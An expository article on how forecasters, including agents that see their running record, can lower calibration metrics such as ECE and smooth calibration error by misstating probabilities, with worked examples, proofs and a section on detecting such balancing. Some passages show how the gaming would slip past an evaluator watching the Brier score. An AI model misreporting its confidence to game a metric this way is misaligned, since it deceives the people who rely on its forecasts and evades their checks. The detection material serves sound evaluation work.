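# How agents that can see their running score game calibration metrics

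## Calibration, proper scores and the running record

A probability forecast states how likely an event is. Weather services, election modellers and tournament forecasters make such forecasts, as do language models that attach a level of confidence to their answers. A single forecast is nearly impossible to fault, since a 70% chance of rain leaves a 30% chance that the day stays dry. Over many forecasts, though, anyone can compare the stated probabilities with what happened. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every probability the forecaster uses, events given that probability happen about that often. For example, rain should fall on about 70% of the days that got a 70% forecast.

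A calibration metric turns that comparison into a single figure that an employer or a tournament can reward. A forecaster that can see its record while it is still forecasting knows which way its past errors lean, and can often improve the figure by stating a probability it doesn't believe. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) defines the alternative, a *truthful forecast*, as the probability of the next event given everything that has happened so far. This theory assumes that the forecaster knows how the outcomes come about. In practice, a forecast is called truthful if it states the probability the forecaster actually believes, so two truthful forecasters may disagree.

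Concern about gaming is at least as old as the Brier score, the best-known score for probability forecasts. Brier (1950), then at the US Weather Bureau, introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He complained that a forecaster facing an arbitrary scoring system often has to choose between ignoring it and letting it determine the forecast, by "hedging" or "playing the system". He noted that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought this difficult, perhaps impossible, for forecasts in general, but believed his score achieved it for probability forecasts.

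### Bins, gaps and the expected calibration error

A forecast is a number *p* between 0 and 1, and its outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Checking calibration starts with sorting the forecasts into *bins* by stated probability, so that all the 20% forecasts are in one bin and all the 90% forecasts in another. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, define the *gap* of a bin as the number of events that happened in it minus the number its stated probability implies. A positive gap means that the forecasts in the bin were too low. In one of their examples, the website FiveThirtyEight had 107,962 forecasts in its 10% bin in 2019. The events happened 9% of the time, which gives a gap of roughly −1,000.

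Suppose a forecaster has built up this record over ten days:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Rainy days implied | Gap | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | −0.7 | 67% |

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin counting in proportion to its size. ("Expected" here just means averaged over the record.) For *T* forecasts,

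ECE = Σ (*n*/*T*) × |*f* − *p*|,

where the sum runs over the bins, *n* is the number of forecasts in a bin, *f* the frequency of the event there and *p* the bin's label. The ten days give 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.17. A quicker route is to add up the gaps, ignoring their signs, and divide by the number of forecasts: 1.7/10 is again 0.17. Some theorists skip the division. In Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, errors run from 0 to *T* instead of from 0 to 1, and the same record would score 1.7.

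The calibration score depends heavily on how wide the bins are. Foster and Hart point out that the strict definition puts forecasts of 69.9% and 70% in different bins, so a tiny change in the forecasts can change the score a lot. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* lists ten simulated forecasts, with nine different values, of whether a stock will rise. With one bin per value, eight of the nine bins hold a single forecast, and the ECE is 0.30. If the forecasts are instead grouped into two bins, below and above 50%, and the sum of the probabilities in each bin is taken as the expected number of events, the ECE is 0.14. An ECE computed on a short record gives little information about calibration unless the forecaster often repeats the same probabilities.

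Calibration matters mainly because other people use the forecasts. Foster and Hart describe a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can decide at what chance of rain to carry an umbrella and apply that rule anywhere. If not, the traveller must first learn the local forecaster's habits. They also describe a large online retailer whose purchasing team had learned to buy more than its uncalibrated sales forecasts suggested. When a calibrated and much more accurate model replaced the old one, the company lost money until the team adjusted.

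### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* scores each forecast from the number stated and the outcome. It is *proper* if, whatever the forecaster believes, no other report has a better expected score than the truthful one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea to I. J. Good in 1952.

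The *Brier score* is the mean of (*p* − *y*)² over all forecasts, so it is a penalty and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier's own formula also adds the squared error on "no rain", which doubles every figure for yes/no events. His ten sample rain forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the scale now usual.)

The proof that it is strictly proper takes three lines. Let the forecaster believe that the event has probability *q*, and let it report *p*. With probability *q* the penalty is (1 − *p*)², and otherwise it is *p*². The expected penalty is therefore

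*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q* − 2*qp* + *p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot control *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how uncertain the event is. The other term is the squared distance between the report *p* and the belief *q*, so it is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

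The *logarithmic score* is the other standard example. The penalty is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of snow therefore receives a penalty of 0.357 if it snows and 1.204 if it doesn't. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero again gives *p* = *q*. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score at the extremes, because a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

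Some scores look sensible but are not proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* uses the linear score as a contrast, where the penalty is the distance |*p* − *y*| between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Under this score, rounding a belief to the nearer of 0 or 1 always minimizes the expected penalty, unless the belief is exactly one half.

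### Calibration is only part of accuracy

A calibrated forecaster can be nearly useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows this with weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one. Another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days, both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 0.25.

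The Brier score distinguishes them because it is the sum of two quantities. In a bin with label *p* where the event happened with frequency *f*, the average penalty is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)², by the same algebra as in the proof above, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. The *calibration* part of the Brier score is the average of (*p* − *f*)² over all forecasts. The ECE averages the same distances without squaring them, and on a long record the two go to zero together. The *refinement* part is the average of *f*(1 − *f*), the variation left inside the bins, and it is low when the forecaster has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

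| Forecasts in alternating weather | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on rainy days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% on rainy days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The bottom row is also from Foster and Hart. That forecaster sorts the days perfectly but puts the wrong labels on them, which is a much smaller fault here than failing to sort them. Wrong labels are also easy to correct afterwards by replacing each one with the frequency observed in its bin, which removes the calibration part of the Brier score and leaves the refinement part unchanged. Foster and Hart therefore advise testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Brier made part of this point in 1950, when he remarked that a good match between stated and observed probabilities isn't enough to show how useful forecasts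 are, and that one also has to know how often the forecaster uses the extreme classes.

The ten-day record with the ECE of 0.17 has a Brier score of 0.273, of which 0.036 is calibration and 0.237 is refinement. Rain fell on five of the ten days, so a forecaster who said 50% every morning would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, both better. The forecaster in the table did know something about the weather, since the refinement term is 0.013 below 0.25, but the 0.036 penalty for miscalibrated probabilities outweighed that gain.

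### Why the record changes the incentive

The Brier score of a record is the average of separate daily scores, and later forecasts can't change the score for a day that is over. So the forecaster's best report tomorrow is the truthful one, whatever came before, at least while the reward changes linearly with the total score. Gneiting and Raftery state the underlying mathematical result, that sums of proper scores are proper.

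The ECE doesn't break up like that, because each gap builds up over many days and a new forecast can widen or narrow it. The forecast that gives the lowest ECE therefore depends on the earlier record. If the ten-day record continues to an eleventh day and the forecaster is certain that it will stay dry, the truthful forecast of 0% opens a new bin with no gap. The old gaps still add up to 1.7, so the ECE is 1.7/11, or 0.155. If the forecaster says 20% instead, the dry day goes into the bin where it had rained too often and shrinks that gap from 1.0 to 0.8. The ECE drops to 1.5/11, or 0.136. The false forecast makes the Brier score worse, however, at 0.252 against 0.248 for the truthful one. If it had rained too little in the 20% bin before then, the same false forecast would have made the ECE worse as well.

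Truthful forecasters also have such gaps, by chance. Someone who says 50% before each of 100 tosses of a fair coin gives the correct probability every time, but their ECE still averages about 0.04 because heads seldom comes up exactly 50 times. Gokul and colleagues note that this sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many. A forecaster willing to cancel past errors with later forecasts can sometimes eliminate this error entirely.

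The Brier score is not a full substitute for calibration metrics because it mixes the forecaster's errors with the unpredictability of the events. Even the best possible forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25 on every toss. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore class proper scores as "incomplete" measures of calibration, meaning that correct forecasts can still receive a large penalty. A metric that goes to zero when the probabilities are right has to be calculated from the whole record, and this creates the incentive to misreport.

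Even a mild dependence on the whole record is enough to make a score improper. Meteorologists often convert the Brier score into a *skill score*, 1 − *B*/*B*ref, where *B* is the forecaster's Brier score and *B*ref is that of an unskilled reference, commonly a constant forecast equal to the frequency of rain in the same sample. The divisor then depends on all the outcomes, so the skill score is no longer an average of separate marks. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that it is also no longer proper, except in the limit of a very long record. Murphy found in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate, so this flaw is small compared with the ECE's.

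### Three questions to ask of any scheme

Whether a scheme for judging forecasters encourages honesty depends on its metric, but also on what the forecaster sees before the next forecast and how the final score determines the reward.

A forecaster's *running record* consists of the forecasts and outcomes it has seen so far, and any score it can compute from them. In the set-up that Haghtalab and colleagues study, the forecaster states a probability and learns the outcome before stating the next probability. Hiding the score from this forecaster would achieve very little, because it can compute the score itself if it remembers its forecasts. Withholding the outcomes would prevent it from adjusting its forecasts in response to past errors. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) analyses contests with this property, in which everyone submits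 all forecasts before the first event resolves, though forecasters may still have other reasons to misreport.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper assumes a forecaster who wants the best expected score, which fits someone whose pay is the score itself. Witkowski and colleagues observe that such payments are rare outside experimental labs and that most real forecasting settings are competitions. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning contests, ranks the models that people submit. A contestant who gains nothing by coming second cares about the chance of finishing first, and a forecast can raise that chance while making the expected score worse. Two schemes can therefore use the same strictly proper metric and show forecasters the same information,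 but reward them so differently that the truthful forecast is the best one in only one of the schemes.

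## Cancelling past errors with later forecasts

On the eleventh day of the rain record, one false forecast narrowed one gap. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities of the coming events can reduce the ECE much further, on some sequences to exactly zero. Qiao and Zhao (2025) write in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that, under most calibration measures, a forecaster may have reason to announce a 50% chance of rain while knowing for certain that it will rain.

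### An example with 300 events

Suppose a forecaster predicts 300 events one at a time, learning each outcome before making the next forecast. The first 100 are flips of a fair coin, with heads counting as 1. The next 100 events are certain not to happen, and the last 100 are certain to happen. The forecaster knows all this in advance. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, described a sequence of this kind, which they called "cover-up", and Gokul and colleagues use it with the blocks in this order.

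Suppose the coin comes up heads in 56 of the 100 flips. The truthful forecaster said 50% before each flip, so its 50% bin has a gap of 56 − 50 = +6. The forecaster then says 0% a hundred times and 100% a hundred times, and is right every time. The only gap is from the coin flips, so the ECE is 6/300, or 0.02.

The strategic forecaster also says 50% before each flip, and it keeps saying 50% when the sure zeros begin. Each of these extra forecasts adds 0.5 to the number of events the bin implies and nothing to the number that occurred, so the gap between the two shrinks by 0.5. After 12 of them the bin holds 112 forecasts and 56 events, exactly half. From then on the forecaster tells the truth, and its ECE is zero.

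| | Truthful | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 50% | 100 | 112 |
| Events among them | 56 | 56 |
| Gap of the 50% bin | +6 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.020 | 0 |
| Calibration part of the Brier score | 0.001 | 0 |
| Refinement part | 0.082 | 0.093 |
| Brier score | 0.083 | 0.093 |

The Brier score gets worse because 12 events that the forecaster could have predicted with certainty are now in the same bin as coin flips. The resulting loss in refinement is about nine times the gain in calibration.

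If the coin had landed heads 44 times, the forecaster would have forecast the sure zeros truthfully, then said 50% on 12 of the sure ones. The sequence has enough sure events of both kinds to offset any result of the flips, so the strategic forecaster's ECE is always zero. The truthful forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013 over many repetitions.

The forecaster doesn't need to see its score, since it can calculate the number 12 from the count of heads and its own forecasts. In the formal model of Haghtalab and colleagues, a forecasting strategy is a rule that turns past outcomes into the next forecast. Past forecasts aren't an input, because the forecaster can reconstruct them from the outcomes and its own rule. Keeping the bin edges secret wouldn't help much, since two forecasts of 50% always land in the same bin.

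However, Qiao and Valiant point out that a machine-learning classifier that labels all its data in a single batch can't cancel out errors this way.

### What it costs to close a gap

The sure events in the example make the trick easy to follow, but the forecaster doesn't need them. If it believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the gap of bin *p* changes by *q* − *p* on average. The expected squared error on that event rises by (*p* − *q*)², as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. Closing one unit of gap therefore costs |*p* − *q*| in total squared error, which means that small lies are cheaper than big ones. For a gap of +6 in the 50% bin, the figures are:

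| True probability of the events called 50% | Average number of false forecasts | Average added squared error, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 30 | 1.2 |
| 45% | 120 | 0.3 |

A forecaster with a long record ahead of it can afford to be patient, and the damage to its accuracy is then slight.

All the events in the table are less likely than 50%, because only those can shrink a positive gap. If every remaining event has a 75% chance, each further forecast of 50% widens the gap on average. Qiao and Valiant used this obstacle to prove that an opponent who keeps moving the probabilities to the unhelpful side can stop a forecaster from cancelling many of its errors, which forces the total error to grow faster than the square root of the number of events.

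Qiao and Valiant also describe a way to lower the ECE without a running record. Suppose there are 1,000 independent events, 100 at each probability from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points. A truthful forecaster has ten bins, each with its own chance error, and these add up to an ECE of about 0.030. A forecaster who always says 55%, the average probability, has only one bin. Most of the chance errors cancel within it, so the ECE is about 0.010. However, this forecaster's Brier score is worse, at 0.248 compared with 0.165 for the truthful one.

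This forecaster's miscalibration is visible if someone checks its score early. If the events come in rising order of probability, then after 300 events its forecasts imply that 165 should have occurred, but only about 60 have, so its ECE is around 0.35. Qiao and Valiant's opponent exploits this by waiting until the error is large and then making all the remaining outcomes the same, so that the forecaster can no longer cancel the error.

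### How far a truthful forecaster can fall behind

Haghtalab and colleagues set out to quantify how much existing calibration measures reward misreporting. They credit Foster and Hart, and Qiao and Valiant, with the observation that a forecaster can lower its ECE by forecasting according to the past. Their basic construction is a sequence of *T* events divided into *T*/3 blocks of three. Each block is a coin flip followed by a sure zero and a sure one.

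The strategic forecaster says 50% for the coin flip. If the coin comes up heads, it says 50% for the sure zero and then 100% for the sure one. If the coin comes up tails, it says 0% for the sure zero and then 50% for the sure one. Either way, the 50% bin gets two forecasts and one event, so every block ends with no gap in any bin.

The truthful forecaster predicts 50% for the coin flips and 0% or 100% for the outcomes that are certain. After *T*/3 flips, chance typically makes the number of heads differ from half the flips by an amount proportional to √*T*. This difference is the forecaster's total error, so its average ECE shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*.

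With 100 blocks, the strategic forecaster's Brier score is 0.167, twice the truthful forecaster's. It does worse than the forecaster in the earlier example because it corrects every flip immediately, including the many that later flips would have cancelled by chance.

The difference can be far larger for the ECE. Haghtalab and colleagues change the construction so that the uncertain event in each block has a different probability between 25% and 75%. The truthful forecaster now puts each uncertain event into a bin by itself. A bin with one forecast of 61% has a gap of either +0.39 or −0.61, and each such bin has a gap of at least 0.25 in size. The total error is therefore at least *T*/3 × 1/4 = *T*/12, and the average ECE is at least 0.083 however long the record gets. The strategic forecaster calls all the uncertain events 50%, uses the sure events as before, and scores zero.

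The ECE gives truthful forecasters a worse score for being precise. Qiao and Zheng (2024) describe an extreme case in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*. If a forecaster with a perfectly calibrated record of 50% forecasts changes each one by a different tiny amount, the ECE jumps from zero to about 0.5. Sorting forecasts into a few wide bins removes most of this penalty, but it doesn't remove the √*T* advantage, because the coin flips already share a bin.

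Theorists have proposed smoother measures to fix this sensitivity, and Haghtalab and colleagues examined those too. They define a *truthfulness gap* as a pair of errors on the same sequence, the error a strategic forecaster can reach and the error of the truthful one. All figures are expected totals.

| Measure | What it measures | Strategic | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Sum of the gaps, ignoring signs | 0 | order *T* |
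| Maximum swap regret | The most a decision-maker could have gained by replacing each stated probability with a better one | 0 | order *T* |
| Smooth calibration error | Gaps, where opposite gaps at nearby probabilities largely cancel | 0 | order √*T* |
| Distance from calibration | The smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated | 0 | order √*T* |
| Interval calibration error | Gaps within intervals, plus a penalty for wide intervals | 0 | order √*T* |
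| Laplace-kernel calibration error | A variant of the smooth error with other weights | 0 | order √*T* |
| U-calibration error | The most a decision-maker could have gained by using one fixed probability throughout | constant | order √*T* |

Besides proper scoring rules, only two measures in the paper's survey avoid a large gap. One is the smooth error with √*T* added, which penalizes even perfect foresight. The other is the paper's own repaired measure.

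The U-calibration entry involves a different kind of misreport, which starts before there is any error to correct. For example, suppose 100 coin flips are followed by 100 outcomes that are certain to be 1. If the forecaster truthfully said 50% on the flips, a surplus of heads could not be corrected later, because no outcomes certain to be 0 follow. The forecaster instead says 62.5% from the first flip, which almost guarantees fewer heads than forecast, by 12.5 on average. It then keeps saying 62.5% on the certain outcomes, each of which reduces the deficit by 0.375, until the deficit is nearly gone. Qiao and Zhao later found sequences on which truthful forecasters do even worse under U-calibration, with a total error of order *T*.

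### Independent events without sure things

Each row of the table uses one sequence chosen to make the truthful forecaster score badly, and real forecasters seldom get to predict a certain outcome after every coin flip. But the case against the smooth measures is stronger, because Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can game the distance from calibration even on a sequence of fair coin flips, where 50% looks like the only sensible forecast.

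With 10,000 flips, their strategy could have the forecaster say 50% for the first 5,000. The number of heads will typically be off by about 35, so suppose there are 35 too many. The forecaster then says 52% until the combined surplus in both bins is gone. Each flip reduces the surplus by 0.02 on average, so this takes about 1,750 flips. The forecaster treats the remaining 3,250 flips as a new sequence and starts again at 50%. Each round almost always succeeds and uses at least half of the remaining flips, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

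After the first round, the 50% bin has a gap of +35 and the 52% bin a gap of −35. The ECE adds their sizes to get 70, so the forecaster gains nothing on that metric. The *smooth calibration error* is the largest possible weighted sum of the gaps, where each weight is between −1 and 1 and the weights of two bins differ by no more than their labels do. The labels here are 0.02 apart, so the sum can't exceed 35 × 0.02 = 0.7. A truthful forecaster's smooth error over all 10,000 flips averages about 40.

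The strategy barely reduces accuracy. The false forecasts of the first round add 1,750 × 0.02² = 0.7 to a total squared error of 2,500, so an evaluator who monitored the Brier score as a safeguard would not notice them.

Haghtalab and colleagues extended the result to every *product distribution*, meaning any sequence of independent events, each with its own fixed probability. If all the probabilities stay some fixed distance away from 0 and 1, the truthful forecaster's total smooth calibration error is at least of order √*T*. A strategic forecaster who knows the probabilities in advance can keep its error to the order of (log *T*)^1.5, which grows far more slowly. Both bounds also hold for the distance from calibration. Only the truthful forecaster's bound needs the restriction on the probabilities, because a truthful forecaster makes no errors when the outcomes are certain.

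Their strategy first compares the average probability in the first half of the sequence with the average over the whole. If the two are close, it proceeds much as Qiao and Zheng's does. If they are clearly different, the forecaster states a single number halfway between them. With 5,000 events at 20% followed by 5,000 at 80%, it would say 35% throughout the first half, and about 750 fewer events would happen than it had forecast. It would then keep saying 35% for roughly 1,670 of the likelier events, until the extra occurrences made up that deficit. Over those 6,670 forecasts, its Brier score would be about 0.23, against 0.16 for stating the true probabilities. The theorem guarantees a low calibration error, but achieving it can make the forecasts less accurate.

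The truthful forecaster's score of 40 on 10,000 flips is an average error of only 0.004, which would pass any reasonable threshold. In practice, the strategy's advantage matters when someone ranks forecasters by calibration and the differences between them are that small. The theorem leaves out the constants, so it doesn't show how long a record has to be before the strategy helps.

### Checking a record for balancing

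Foster and Hart suggest in a footnote that it might be interesting to check whether successful real-world forecasters balance current errors against past ones. They add that they aren't accusing anyone of doing so consciously. Such a check can be derived from the definition of a truthful forecast.

Let *G* be the gap of a bin just before the forecaster adds another forecast *p* to it, and let *e* = *y* − *p* be the error of that forecast, where *y* is the outcome. A truthful forecast takes into account everything so far, including *G*, so its error averages zero whether *G* is positive or negative, and the product *G* × *e* also averages zero. A forecaster who balances past errors tends to have negative errors when *G* is positive and positive errors when *G* is negative, which makes the product negative on average. Foster and Hart's condition for forecast hedging requires the expected product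 to be zero or less.

Adding up the products over a whole bin gives a simple result. Each forecast changes the squared gap from *G*² to (*G* + *e*)² = *G*² + 2*Ge* + *e*², so

Σ *Ge* = ½ (final gap² − Σ *e*²).

For a truthful forecaster, the squared final gap should therefore equal the sum of the squared errors on average. A balancer's gaps are too small for the number of forecasts it has made. In the 300-event example, half the difference between the two quantities in the 50% bin is ½(36 − 25) = +5.5 for the truthful forecaster and ½(0 − 28) = −14 for the strategic one.

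A gap of zero in one bin is weak evidence of gaming, because a truthful forecaster of 112 coin flips would end with a gap of exactly zero about 7.5% of the time. The suspicion becomes serious only if many bins, or many separate periods, all end with gaps this small. The timing of the errors can be stronger evidence than the final gap. The last 12 forecasts of 50% all came while the gap was positive, and none of the events happened. If the forecasts were truthful, the chance of 12 such misses in a row would be 1 in 4,096. But an evaluator who picks out that stretch after seeing the record exaggerates the evidence. It is safer to decide beforehand to average all errors that follow a positive gap, and separately all errors that follow a negative one.

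The check assumes that the forecaster knew the outcomes behind *G* when it made the next forecast, so in a tournament with many open questions, the evaluator has to reconstruct the gap as it stood on the day of that forecast. The check also assumes that an honest forecaster's probabilities are right. When they are wrong, it can flag an honest forecaster or miss one that is gaming the metric.

A forecaster who doesn't notice that rainy and dry days alternate might say 50% every day. The gap is positive after each rainy day and the next day is dry, so the record looks like perfect balancing. Someone who overreacts to feedback can also have positive errors followed by negative ones. If too many of their 50% events have happened, they raise their later forecasts too far, and the errors turn negative.

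Honest mistakes can also hide balancing. When events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen 40% of the time, the gap is positive and keeps growing, and the errors stay positive on average, so the products are positive. If the forecaster also does a little balancing, the two effects can cancel out.

A careful balancer can avoid the bin-by-bin check. Qiao and Zheng's strategy puts its corrections in a new bin at 52%, which has no earlier gap. The evaluator would have to compare the corrections with the combined gap of neighbouring bins instead. Even then, the correction could be hard to distinguish from chance, because in the example it amounts to 35 events over 1,750 flips, where chance typically produces a deviation of about 21.

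## Looking calibrated without knowing anything

The forecasters in the previous section used the true probabilities of the events to cancel their old errors, but they didn't need to know them. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can bring the ECE of their rain forecasts as close to zero as they like in the long run. This works even if an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts chooses the weather, as long as the forecaster may pick some forecasts at random. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2023), editors kept rejecting the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the 1991 technical report.

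### Why the forecaster has to randomize

If a forecaster follows a fixed rule with no randomness, an opponent who knows the rule can work out tomorrow's forecast in advance. The simplest way to exploit this, given by Foster and Hart, is to make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It then rains after every forecast of 30% and stays dry after every forecast of 80%. Each forecast is wrong by at least 0.5, and all the errors in a bin have the same sign, so the ECE never falls below 0.5.

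A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random between two forecasts. The opponent may know the odds of each, but must choose the weather before seeing which one is drawn. The guarantee for random forecasts no longer holds if the outcome can depend on the forecast drawn, as it can when people react to a published forecast.

The trap also relies on sharp edges between bins. A forecaster who alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% against this opponent gets rain after every 49.9% and a dry day after every 50.1%, so its ECE is 0.501. Pooled into one bin, the same forecasts average 50% and it rains on half the days, which is perfect calibration. Foster and Hart prove that if forecasts pass gradually from one bin to the next, a forecaster can achieve a weaker kind of calibration without randomizing, even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

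### A procedure that only looks back

Foster and Hart also give a very simple procedure for the strict definition. The forecaster uses only the probabilities on a grid, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps track of the gap of each one. Each day it does one of two things:

- If some grid point has a gap of zero, it states that probability.
- Otherwise it finds two neighbouring grid points where the lower one has a positive gap and the upper one a negative gap, and draws between them at random. The chance of drawing each point is inversely proportional to the size of its gap.

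Such neighbours always exist. The gap at 0% can't be negative, because there can't be fewer than zero rainy days, and the gap at 100% can't be positive. If neither gap is zero, the sign must change from plus to minus somewhere in between.

Suppose the gap is +2 at 40% and −3 at 50%. The forecaster then says 40% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4, which makes the average gap 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. As in the check for balancing, what matters is the product of the old gap *G* and the new error *e*:

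| Forecast drawn | Probability of drawing it | *G* × *e* if it rains | *G* × *e* if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 = +1.2 | 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −3 × 0.5 = −1.5 | −3 × (−0.5) = +1.5 |
| Average | | +0.12 | +0.12 |

The average is 0.12 whatever the weather, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing it. If the forecaster had said 50%, the opponent could have chosen dry weather and made the product 1.5.

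The sum of the squared gaps changes by 2*Ge* + *e*² each day. Here the expected value of *Ge* is 0.12, so the expected first term is 0.24. The 0.12 equals 0.6 × 2 × 0.1, where 0.1 is the distance between the two forecasts, so a finer grid makes it smaller. The second term is never more than 1, so over *T* days it adds at most *T*, which is negligible compared with the *T*²/4 that a forecaster could accumulate by saying 50% every day if it never rained.

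A variant that uses each bin's average error instead of its gap has a better guarantee. With grid points 1/*N* apart, the expected ECE ends up no higher than 1/(2*N*), or 0.05 on a grid of tenths. No procedure can guarantee less on that grid, because if it rains each day with an independent probability of 5%, every available forecast is at least 0.05 away from that probability.

In a city where it rains every day, the procedure soon settles on 100%. Each lower forecast gets a positive gap the first time the forecaster uses it, while the gap at 100% stays at zero. The forecaster therefore makes at most ten wrong forecasts, with gaps that add up to at most 5.5. After 1,000 days its ECE is at most 0.0055, even though it has learned nothing about why it rains. Foster and Hart call "forecasting" a misnomer for this and suggest "backcasting", since the procedure corrects its past record and makes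 no real prediction about tomorrow.

### Why ignorance is no obstacle

Hart's own 1995 proof of the theorem treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker". If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could work out the chance of rain each day and state it, rounded to the grid, so every rainmaker strategy has a good reply. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if the game is finite and players may randomize, there is then a single strategy that does equally well against every rainmaker, and the forecaster can use it without knowing which one it faces.

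The proof also shows how many days are enough to reach a given expected ECE. With *N* grid points, rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to the ECE. Chance adds at most ½√(*N*/*T*) on average, because the *T* days are spread over *N* bins. With 10 grid points and 1,000 days, each of these limits is 0.05, so the expected ECE is at most 0.1. With 100 grid points and a million days, the bound falls to 0.01.

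An evaluator who demanded faster progress than this to catch ignorant forecasters would also fail honest experts. Hart points out that even a forecaster who knows the probabilities would need a record about this long if the chance of rain varied evenly between 0 and 100% and it rounded its forecasts to the same grid.

### How fast the error can shrink

The best grid balances the rounding error against the chance error. The total error, before division by *T*, is then of order *T*^(2/3), and the ECE shrinks like *T*^(−1/3). Foster and Vohra's bound was the best known for more than two decades, until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) proved that some forecaster can do better, without showing by how much. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit figure,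 an exponent of about 0.6629 instead of 2/3.

Other results limit how good any guarantee can be. A run of *T* fair coin flips forces a total error of order √*T* on a forecaster who can't predict them. Qiao and Valiant raised the exponent on *T* from 0.5 to 0.528 with an opponent who keeps moving the probabilities in the direction that doesn't help the forecaster. Dagan and colleagues raised it to 0.54389 with an opponent who doesn't look at the forecasts.

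| Bound | Total error | ECE | Increase in record length that halves the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable: Foster and Vohra | *T*^0.667 | *T*^−0.333 | 8 times |
| Achievable: Dai and Fishelson | *T*^0.663 | *T*^−0.337 | 7.8 times |
| Unbeatable: Dagan and colleagues | *T*^0.544 | *T*^−0.456 | 4.6 times |
| Unbeatable: Qiao and Valiant | *T*^0.528 | *T*^−0.472 | 4.3 times |
| Unbeatable: fair coin flips | *T*^0.5 | *T*^−0.5 | 4 times |

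The true rate lies between the second and third rows. The improvement on the classical bound matters more to theorists than to people judging forecasters, since a change from 8 to 7.8 would be too small to notice in a real record.

Dagan and colleagues obtained it by studying a board game, adapted from one that Qiao and Valiant invented for their lower bound. The board is a row of cells, each standing for a small range of probabilities. In each round, the opponent points to an empty cell and the forecaster puts a plus or a minus there, for a positive or a negative gap. The forecaster wants few signs left at the end, and may also remove any plus signs to the right of the cell and any minus signs to the left. This reflects the rule that a positive gap in a bin can be expected to shrink only when the event is less likely than the bin's label.

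The classical rate would be the best possible if every sign could survive, but Dagan and colleagues found a way to remove enough signs to beat it. When a move in the right half of the board clears many minus signs from the left half, the forecaster favours minus signs from then on. The removals offset the extra minus signs, and favouring minus leaves fewer plus signs on the board.

Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it shows that a good strategy exists without giving a practical way to compute it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as *T*^3.5. Foster and Hart's procedure has a weaker guarantee on calibration error, but a person could carry it out with a notebook and a die.

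### Which tests can an ignorant expert pass?

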